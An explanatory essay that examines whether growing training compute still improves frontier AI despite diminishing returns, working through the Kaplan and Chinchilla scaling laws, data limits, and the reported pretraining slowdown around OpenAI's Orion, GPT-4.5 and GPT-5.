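# Diminishing returns to compute, and whether scaling still improves frontier AI systems

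## What are diminishing returns to compute?

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Returns to compute diminish when each additional FLOP improves the model less than the one before.

Developers have still kept buying more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that training compute is growing about fivefold a year. It puts the computing cost of one training run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, at about $500 million. The claim examined here is that this growth continues despite diminishing returns and still improves the best systems. That seems paradoxical partly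 because people use "diminishing returns" for three different claims, any one of which can be true while another is false.

### Where the compute goes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and general stage of training, the model predicts each next token across trillions of tokens of text and code, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. To estimate the compute pretraining requires, Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, use the usual rule of thumb of six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens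 of training text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Post-training covers everything done to the base model after pretraining. Some of it is further training on chosen examples, but much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. Outputs may be judged by human preferences or by an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the outputs and to adjust the parameters. Bengio and colleagues class post-training as moderately compute-intensive and pretraining as highly so, though they add that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute used when the model is run.

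The last kind is inference compute. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so the hypothetical model needs 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, might produce 50,000 tokens and need 10¹⁶ FLOP. Both figures are tiny compared with the training run, but every question requires more inference compute. By the rules of thumb for training and inference, total inference compute overtakes pretraining compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which is 30 trillion in this example. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development rather than on pretraining or inference. "More compute" can therefore mean spending on several different things, and there is no reason to expect the same return on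 each.

### Loss, and why the gains shrink

Pretraining progress is usually measured by the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Take the sentence "The kettle boiled over", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.1, each based on the words before it. The negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 4.61, 1.39 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 2.48. A better model might raise "boiled" to 0.5 and "over" to 0.4, which lowers the loss to 1.96. "Kettle" would remain hard to predict, because thousands of nouns can follow "The" and no amount of training will reveal which one the writer had in mind. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, which is the only part that compute can lower.

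A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss, or some other score, to compute, model size or data. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the version for compute as

L(C) = E + K · C^(−κ)

where E is the irreducible loss, C is compute, K is a constant and κ (kappa) is a small positive exponent that researchers estimate from experiments. Formulas of this shape are power laws. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the derivative: the gain from one more unit of compute is proportional to C^(−(κ+1)), which falls as C rises, whatever positive value κ takes. How fast it falls is an empirical matter, and the measured exponents are small. With an exponent of 0.1 and no irreducible term, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰ or 1,024 times the resources, as *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) works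 out.

### Three claims under one name

"Diminishing returns" can mean that each additional unit of compute improves a system less than the one before. Every power law implies this, and it was true of scaling's most celebrated successes as well as its disappointments.

Diminishing returns can also mean that a new, larger model does worse than the curve fitted to earlier models predicted. An exchange in November 2024 shows the difference between the two meanings. After press reports of a slowdown at the leading laboratories, the economist Scott Sumner wrote *the importance of diminishing returns* for Econlib. He compared a language model to a student who has absorbed ten good economics books and then reads a hundred more, but surely does not end up knowing ten times as much economics. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who has followed scaling closely, replied below the post that nobody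 in the field disputed this, and that engineers had measured the shrinking gains and used them to design the models. In Gwern's view, the reports mattered only because they hinted at something "above and beyond" the predicted decline. Gwern's note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* says that people really use the phrase to mean a result worse than the known power laws would give.

The remaining claim is that the gain is no longer worth the money, whether or not it lies on the curve.

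Gains can shrink even when the other two claims are false. Suppose, for example, that the irreducible loss is 1.50 and that a developer's first three models fit a curve where each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the reducible loss.

| Compute (units) | Loss | Fall since the previous model | Fall per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | | |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 0.0018 |
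| 1,000 (forecast) | 2.01 | 0.13 | 0.00014 |

Each added unit of compute lowers the loss by roughly a twelfth as much as it did one step earlier. The developer trains the fourth model and measures a loss of 2.01, as expected. If a unit costs $1 million, this run cost $900 million more than the previous one. The run was worth the extra money if customers then pay $3 billion more for the new model than they would have paid for the old one, after subtracting the cost of serving them.

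If the measured loss were instead 2.08, the model would fall short of the scaling curve, even if revenue stayed the same. If the loss were 2.01 but the extra revenue were only $200 million, the model would be a bad investment even though the scaling curve held. Something like the second case may have happened with GPT-4.5. Bengio and colleagues describe it as having improved in line with scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that further scaling may not always bring proportionate economic value, and they are right to be cautious, since a company can withdraw a model for many reasons.

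### What would count as evidence

There is little left to test in the claim that gains from added compute shrink. Evidence against it would be a stretch of the curve where equal additions of compute reduced loss by equal or growing amounts, and even the keenest investors in scaling do not promise that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" behind it. A logarithm rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase, so each equal step in intelligence takes ten times the added resources of the last. How steeply the gains shrink is still an open question.

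Writers often mistake a finding about how steeply scores rise with compute for a different finding, such as that models are falling short of the predicted trend. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and calculates that among the largest models a tenfold increase in compute raises scores by only one or two percentage points. This is the "wall" in the title, but any score capped at 100 per cent has to flatten as models approach the maximum. The same analysis finds frontier models clustered along its predicted trend, so they are not falling short of it.

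A shortfall is measured against a forecast, so the cleanest evidence of one would be a large model whose loss was clearly higher than its developer had predicted beforehand from smaller models with the same training recipe. A run of large models that matched their predictions would be evidence against a shortfall. According to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, scaling laws become false only if loss starts to depend on compute in a different way, and a lack of chips or training text does not refute them. The discussion also accepts that the laws fail in a looser, practical sense once nobody can use them to make models better.

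Outsiders seldom see the losses of the largest models and have to judge from test scores and impressions, which is where Gwern's comment on Econlib is most useful. It lists what a rumour of disappointment might cover:

- The training run may have broken down.
- The model may have trained normally and still predicted text less well than it should have.
- The developer may have used only ten times the compute of the previous generation where earlier leaps had used a hundred, in which case a modest gain is just what the curve predicts.
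- Prediction may be on the curve while scores on harder tests stand still.
- The scores may be up while users shrug.

Only the second of these clearly counts against the scaling law for loss. The last two concern how loss relates to usefulness, which is much less well understood. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* says that even where the trends extrapolate, it is unclear how they translate into different behaviour.

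Judging whether scaling is worth the money requires knowing what compute costs and what a better model earns, as well as the scaling exponent. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* calls scaling "simply unsustainable" based on its factor of 1,024, without establishing either of these, although it accepts that there is formally no wall. Altman reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that value grows very quickly. His third observation is that the social and economic value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His logic is sound, since if each step multiplies the cost by ten and the value by more than ten, scaling stays profitable however steeply the gains shrink. But whether value grows that fast is disputed, and Altman runs a company whose funding depends on investors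 believing that it does.

Hao and Merrill try to work out what would have to be true for present trends in training spending to maximise profit. In their model, each customer buys only when quality passes a personal threshold, and the spread of those thresholds determines how much more a firm can charge for a better AI system. If price rises with the logarithm of quality, firms now spend more on training than would maximise profit. For present trends to maximise profit, Hao and Merrill have to assume that price rises almost in proportion to quality. They also find that present trends do not maximise profit if training data, rather than compute, is the scarce input. The model assumes a monopoly, and the real market is nothing like one, so the result is more useful for showing what the optimists have to assume than for judging whether they are right.

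Direct evidence on whether scaling is still worth its price would be financial. Revenue from each generation of models that covered the cost of training the next would suggest that it is, while cancelled data centres and abandoned large models would suggest that it isn't. Rising investment by itself shows only what investors expect, and it can reverse. Bengio and colleagues warn that if revenue disappoints, companies may cut investment sharply, which would slow the growth in training compute.

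### A steady rate and a rising one

Progress per year depends on both the gain per unit of compute, discussed so far, and how fast compute grows. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that AI progress has been impressive over time but unimpressive relative to the resources used. In the invented example, a tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the reducible loss. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the reducible loss therefore shrinks by a fifth every two years. In general, if compute grows exponentially at rate g, the reducible loss shrinks at the steady rate κ × g, and sustaining that rate requires the exponential growth to continue.

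Not all of that growth has to come from more chips. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so a given level of performance needs less compute. Effective compute, the quantity that has to keep growing, is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If the yearly physical budget stays constant, the efficiency of hardware and methods has to keep doubling just to maintain roughly the same pace of improvement. With κ set at 0.063 and efficiency doubling every two years, Lu's formula has the reducible loss falling by about 25 per cent in the first decade and by 20 per cent of the remainder in the second. Without efficiency gains, the falls are 14 per cent and 4 per cent.

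Progress speeds up only if compute grows at an increasing rate or κ gets larger. A single discovery that cuts the required compute to a third gives one jump. Such discoveries sustain the rate of progress if they arrive regularly, and accelerate it only if they arrive increasingly often. Ord notes that algorithmic improvements have so far lowered the constant in front of the law but have not changed how quality scales with resources.

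Whether progress appears to accelerate can also depend on the scale used to plot it. A model's time horizon, a common measure of ability, is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a plot in hours gets steeper and steeper even though the doubling time is constant. Acceleration would mean a shorter doubling time, such as four months instead of seven.

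Among the scenarios for 2030 in Bengio and colleagues, progress "continues" if compute, data and new methods keep growing much as they have, and "accelerates" if AI systems also contribute more and more to their own development. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and its sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that this feedback loop is probably too weak today to make progress accelerate, because improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step. The sequel's editor, introducing it in October 2026, doubts that this matters much while the underlying models are still improving at a "steady and impressive rate". The two positions are compatible, because Naam's argument is about whether progress will speed up, and it could be right even if the present pace holds.

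## How much does more pretraining compute buy?

Most of the figures that people quote on this question come from two studies. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a formula under which halving a model's whole loss takes about a million times the compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one under which halving only the reducible part of the loss takes about 90 times the compute. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from this difference in what is being halved, not from a difference in how well models learn.

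### Kaplan's law

Kaplan's team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. The models had between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion, and they read between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As long as neither the size of the model nor the amount of text held training back, the loss followed a power law:

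L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is compute and C₀ is a constant. This is the scaling law from the previous section, L(C) = E + K · C^(−κ), with the irreducible loss E set to zero and κ set to 0.050. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

Because the exponent is so small, a slight change in it greatly changes the compute needed to halve the loss. Kaplan and colleagues also give a value of 0.057, the slope they measured before correcting for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters). At 0.057, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute.

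The team saw no flattening in the trend but knew it had to flatten eventually, because language is never fully predictable. They estimated that the trend would break down by about 10²⁴ FLOP, at a loss near 1.7, though the compute estimate could be off by about a factor of ten either way. Their recipe spends most new compute on bigger models and adds text only slowly, so beyond that point it predicts a lower loss than another of their fitted laws allows for that amount of text. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox*, which is above the top of the estimated range. The factor of a million therefore describes the small models the team measured and isn't a reliable basis for forecasting a frontier model.

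### Chinchilla's law

Hoffmann's team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

in which

- L is the loss at the end of training;
- E is the irreducible loss, 1.69 in their fit;
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens;
- A and B are constants, 406.4 and 410.7, that set the size of the two penalties;
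- a and b are exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, that set how fast each penalty shrinks.

A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters misses some of what is predictable in text. B/D^b is the loss added by stopping training after D tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model too small for its training text keeps encountering patterns it cannot fully represent, while a model too large for its text has undertrained parameters.

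Compute does not appear in the formula, but training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so C = 6ND. With a fixed budget, a developer can have a larger N only by accepting a smaller D. Replacing D with C/(6N) gives

L − E = A · N^(−a) + B · (6N/C)^b

As N grows, the model-size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. Their sum is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

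a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

Combining this condition with C = 6ND makes the best N proportional to C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D proportional to C^(a/(a+b)). Putting those back into the formula, both penalties shrink as the same power of compute:

L − E = K · C^(−κ), with κ = ab/(a+b)

For exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, κ is (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154. Ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.154), or 70 per cent, of the reducible loss. Two tenfold increases leave 49 per cent of the original reducible loss, and three leave 35 per cent. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/κ), or about 91, times the compute.

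A more direct calculation gives the same number. Halving the model-size penalty takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both penalties takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times the compute.

### Why the two studies disagreed

The two teams disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues advised multiplying both by about 3.2.

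DeepMind tested this against Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. It used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. DeepMind had also changed the training algorithm slightly, and two large runs are weak evidence for a general law, but later models trained according to the same advice have done better than those trained according to Kaplan's.

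Hoffmann's team suspected that Kaplan's had mishandled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Two groups checked in 2024 and found other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) relies mainly on algebra. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers that the network can process. These are a negligible share of a large model but half of one with 20 million parameters, and many of Kaplan's models were smaller than that. Pearce and Song removed the embedding parameters from Chinchilla's formula and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan had used. The best N then grew as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to Kaplan's C^0.73. They also trained five models with fewer than five million parameters each. The same models gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embedding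 parameters and 0.74 when they didn't.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the experimental route, with more than 900 training runs. They copied Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one thing at a time, following the exponent on model size:

- The copy gave 0.84, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before correcting for batch size.
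- Counting the compute used by the network's last layer brought it to 0.71.
- Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, brought it to 0.60. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that small models reached their best stopping point before it ended.
- Lowering the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run, which is what Hoffmann's team had thought decisive, brought it only to 0.57.
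- Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, which is Hoffmann's value.

Similar faults distorted Kaplan's estimate of the returns to compute. Pearce and Song simulated losses from Chinchilla's formula in the same way and fitted them with a power law that had no floor. They got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, compared with Kaplan's 0.057. An exponent of about 0.06 on total loss and one of about 0.15 on reducible loss can therefore describe much the same models. The simulation assumes Chinchilla's formula, so it can show that the two results are compatible but not that the formula is correct.

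### How firm the numbers are

Hoffmann's published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original losses, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 240 of them from the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts. Their fit to these points gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

The original team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a training set of 100 billion tokens. These mistakes explain why the paper's fitted formula called for about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected formula gives about 20.

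| Law | What shrinks | Exponent on compute | Cut from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Total loss | 0.050 | 11% | 1,048,576 times |
| Chinchilla, as published | Reducible loss | 0.154 | 30% | 91 times |
| Chinchilla, corrected | Reducible loss | 0.178 | 34% | 49 times |

A large percentage cut in reducible loss can be a small cut in total loss. At DeepMind's budget for Gopher and Chinchilla, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the corrected formula gives an optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss to 1.92, which removes a third of the reducible part but less than 3 per cent of the total. Gopher's reducible loss is higher by the same formula, at 0.18, because it had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. A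 better balance has the same predicted effect as 2.3 times the compute.

These figures may not carry over to other data. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to their own best-tuned runs and found an exponent of about 0.1. At that rate, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 21 per cent, and halving it would take about 1,000 times the compute. Their models had at most 901 million parameters, and these runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas lowering it over time seemed to make the loss fall faster as compute grew. I would therefore give the estimate of 1,000 less weight than the estimate of 49, though it does show that the plausible range is wide.

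Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked the Chinchilla data for weaknesses in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. The parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15.2 per cent from what a standard formula gives for the same architectures. Refitting the law with three versions of the counts barely changed the exponents, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. The team then deliberately corrupted the counts. Multiplying them all by a constant left the exponents almost unchanged, and random noise had limited effects. Adding or subtracting a fixed number changed the exponents more, because it distorts the counts for small models most. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, gave values of the exponent a from 0.20 to 0.48. If b stays at 0.366, halving the reducible loss would take between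 28 and 220 times the compute across that range. Errors that large are unlikely in a careful study, but leaving out the embedding parameters is an error of this type.

The shape of the formula is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a newer one that keeps Chinchilla's exponents but links model size and data the way Kaplan's team proposed. When fitted to one full set of training runs, the two formulas are about equally accurate at the furthest extrapolation. When they are fitted to only a sparse subset of those runs, Chinchilla's error there is about six times as large as the newer formula's. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses the same problem, which it calls the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well.

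### Why a power law at all?

No accepted theory predicts these exponents. Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the gas laws, which were known before anyone explained them by the motion of molecules, and hoped for a similar explanation. They noted that power laws also appear in other statistical methods, where the exponent is very roughly one divided by the number of relevant features in the data.

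*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud and colleagues, gives a more intuitive account, based on the idea that text contains many separate patterns, a few very common and most rare. It assumes that a model learns the most common patterns first, and that the k-th most common accounts for a share of the loss proportional to 1/k^(1+s), where s is positive. After the model has learned n patterns, the remaining loss is then roughly proportional to 1/n^s, which is a power law. Returns diminish because each new pattern is useful less often than the one before.

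Theory gives some idea of how good returns might get. In simple cases that mathematicians can analyse, the penalties for model size and data shrink with exponents of about one half. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that both of their exponents were lower and urged researchers to raise them. If a and b were both one half, κ would be 0.25 and halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute. Nothing guarantees that the present exponents will hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

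### Ord's scaling paradox

In his essay, Ord asks how scaling can have worked so well when the laws behind it look so bad. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under Kaplan's law, accuracy grows as the 20th root of compute, so compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists seldom see powers above three in problems they consider tractable. Ord also reads the result off Kaplan's chart, where cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. Ord's figures are correct for the models that Kaplan's team trained.

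He also argues that returns diminish even faster in Hoffmann's Chinchilla results. If loss followed a power law in compute, the curve would be straight on a chart with logarithmic axes. Hoffmann's curve flattens, so each gain in accuracy takes even more compute than a power law would predict.

Ord is right about this too by his own measure, and he could have put it more strongly. At Chinchilla's budget, a 1 per cent increase in compute lowers the total loss by only about 0.014 per cent under the corrected formula. Near that budget, the compute required grows as roughly the 70th power of accuracy. No amount of compute could double the accuracy from there, because the loss would have to fall below 1.82, the formula's minimum.

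But the bend comes mostly from the irreducible loss. Any power law with a floor bends on such a chart as it nears the floor, and it straightens once E is subtracted. Compute then grows as the 5.6th power of one over the reducible loss, or as the 6.5th power with Hoffmann's original exponents, which is still steep but far less so than the 20th power. Porian and colleagues similarly attribute the contrast between Kaplan's straight line and Hoffmann's bent one partly to different ways of counting FLOP and partly to Hoffmann's larger budgets, which brought the loss closer to its floor. Their own fit, which includes a floor, also correctly predicted the loss of a further model they trained with more compute than any in the fit.

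Kaplan's team had already given a reason to measure loss from the floor. If a string of random tokens were added to every passage, every model's loss would rise by the same amount, because no model can predict random tokens. If that amount were 1.0, ten times the compute would lower the loss in the Chinchilla example from 2.97 to 2.92. The gain in Ord's accuracy would shrink by about a third, even though the models would have learned just as much about language. Ord's accuracy therefore depends on how much noise the text contains, which makes it a poor guide to returns on compute.

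Measuring from the floor also has a drawback, because nobody can observe the floor. The published and corrected Chinchilla fits use largely the same runs, yet their estimates of it differ by more than 0.1, which is large compared with the total reducible loss of a Chinchilla-sized model, about 0.16. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size grow more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law allows. The floor can't explain this, since changing its value, E, in their formula cannot produce that slowdown. They took it to mean that the best models may be even smaller than the power law predicts, which leaves open whether returns get worse.

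So the second step of the argument does not show that Chinchilla found worse returns than Kaplan. Ord's wider point, that each gain takes a great deal more compute, still holds. On his figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. If OpenAI had balanced parameters and text perfectly each time, Chinchilla's law predicts that each generation would have removed roughly half of the reducible loss left by the previous one. This calculation does not explain how a reduction of that size produces a visible leap in ability.

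Ord's explanation for the paradox is economic. When researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei saw the early scaling laws, AI training was still cheap by the standards of large companies, so a developer could afford to spend thousands of times more than anyone had ever spent on a machine-learning experiment. The potential payoff was also enormous, since sufficiently good systems might do more than half of all human work or bring forward centuries of scientific progress. Revenue might rise faster than the technical scores, or AI systems might become able to improve themselves before the money ran out. Scaling is still inefficient, and Ord suggests this is a hint that better methods remain to be found, since people learn from far less text.

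### When fresh text runs out

Chinchilla's law assumes that text grows along with the model. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. A developer needs roughly ten times the text for every hundredfold increase in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the text should grow by a factor of about 2.2.

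*Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that developers will exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At that ratio, compute rises with the square of the amount of text, so the tenfold range for text becomes a hundredfold range for compute, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

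Developers often train models on much more text than the 20-to-1 rule calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Under the corrected formula, a model a quarter of the optimal size, trained on four times the text, takes the same compute to train and ends with about 12 per cent more reducible loss. This trade-off is worthwhile for a company with many users, but it uses up the available text faster.

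Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Suppose a developer has a well-balanced model and no more text. Under the corrected formula, the model-size penalty makes up 51 per cent of the reducible loss and the data penalty 49 per cent. More compute can go only into a larger model, which leaves the data penalty unchanged. The first tenfold increase in compute still cuts the reducible loss by 28 per cent, compared with 34 per cent if text were plentiful. The next cuts what remains by 18 per cent, and the one after that by 10 per cent. However large the budget, the total reduction could not exceed 51 per cent of the original reducible loss.

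Even this is optimistic, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models that saw less than one full pass of their data. A model that is very large relative to its training text can overfit, meaning it memorises that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid this.

The obvious response to a shortage of text is to reuse it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as an equal amount of fresh text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. Repetition therefore only delays the shortage, and Villalobos's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for it.

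Researchers have since begun to ask what a developer should do with plenty of compute but a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues worked with only 200 million tokens. Adding parameters and passes over the text led to overfitting. They got much better results by making weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values, about 30 times stronger than usual. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. They estimate that these methods together matched their baseline's best achievable loss with about a fifth of the text.

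In effect, this turns spare compute into the equivalent of more text. If it worked equally well at the frontier, a fivefold gain would allow about 25 times more compute before text became the limit again. But a frontier training set is tens of thousands of times larger than the one in these experiments, and the prediction that the gain would persist with more text comes from a scaling law that the team fitted to their own small runs.

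## Has pretraining stalled at the frontier?

Researchers fitted the scaling laws to models much smaller than the ones companies now sell. Until late 2026, outsiders had only leaks, prices and test scores to judge whether the laws still held at the frontier. OpenAI then published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5. The losses barely changed between 2023 and the end of 2025 and fell quickly in 2026, so OpenAI's pretraining did stall for a time. The most likely reason is that the company struggled to train bigger models well, and there is little sign that the scaling law itself broke.

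### The reports about Orion

In November 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to the outlet's sources, Orion matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training, and it was better with language but perhaps no better at coding. Within days, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* described similar trouble with a new version of Google's Gemini and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus.

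The year's releases were consistent with a stall in pretraining. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, noted that the leading laboratories had spent a year releasing smaller models that were surprisingly strong, but had released no bigger models that were dramatically better than their predecessors.

These reports gave no losses, so they could not show whether Orion had missed its forecast. Orion reportedly matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training, which is compatible with the scaling law. If OpenAI planned to give Orion ten times GPT-4's compute, it would have used twice GPT-4's compute by then. A model partway through training usually predicts a little worse than one that has finished on the same budget, because the learning rate is still high, so Orion should have roughly matched GPT-4 at that point. The rest of the run would multiply the compute by five, which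 at Chinchilla's exponent of about 0.15 would cut the reducible loss by a fifth. That would still have disappointed anyone hoping for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 70 times the compute on Toby Ord's figures.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the earliest believers in scaling, told Reuters the same month that the gains from scaling pretraining had levelled off. He said the 2010s were "the age of scaling" and researchers were now back in an age of discovery. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, since there is only one internet. This is mainly an argument about data, and running short of text would not refute the scaling law. Sutskever had also left OpenAI that spring to found a rival company, so he may not have seen OpenAI's latest results.

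SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, gave a contrary account in December. It wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model performed well. Anthropic then kept it in-house and used it to generate training data and judge outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved a great deal without becoming much more expensive to run. If this is right, a company may hold back a large model because it earns more by using it to train a cheaper one. But SemiAnalysis, like the news outlets, relied largely on what insiders told it.

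The pessimistic account spread well beyond the industry. Caputo (2025) warned in January, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that governments were basing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, while growing evidence suggested that this approach "may be hitting a wall".

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and called it the company's largest model so far. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, estimated its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. He found that everything was a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million tokens of output, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, the smaller model that most of its customers were using. In April it told developers it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its programming interface that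 summer.

The next flagship was probably a step down in compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reached this conclusion about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, even after counting the reinforcement learning as well as the pretraining. Each earlier numbered GPT had used more compute than the one before. Epoch's explanation has two parts:

- Companies had only recently learned to train models to reason at length, and they were still spending far less on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. An extra dollar therefore bought more improvement in reinforcement learning.
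- OpenAI could not quickly have scaled up reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5. It would have needed more training tasks, more trial runs and more time, while competitors were releasing models every few months. Training a smaller model harder was faster.

Epoch expected the dip to be temporary, because spending on reinforcement learning could grow so quickly only while it was small, and because OpenAI was building much larger data centres. OpenAI has not confirmed the estimate, but GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens is consistent with a smaller model.

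GPT-5's success shows that pretraining was no longer the best use of OpenAI's next dollar in 2025. This only compares pretraining with other ways to spend the money, so it would be true even if GPT-4.5's loss had matched its forecast exactly.

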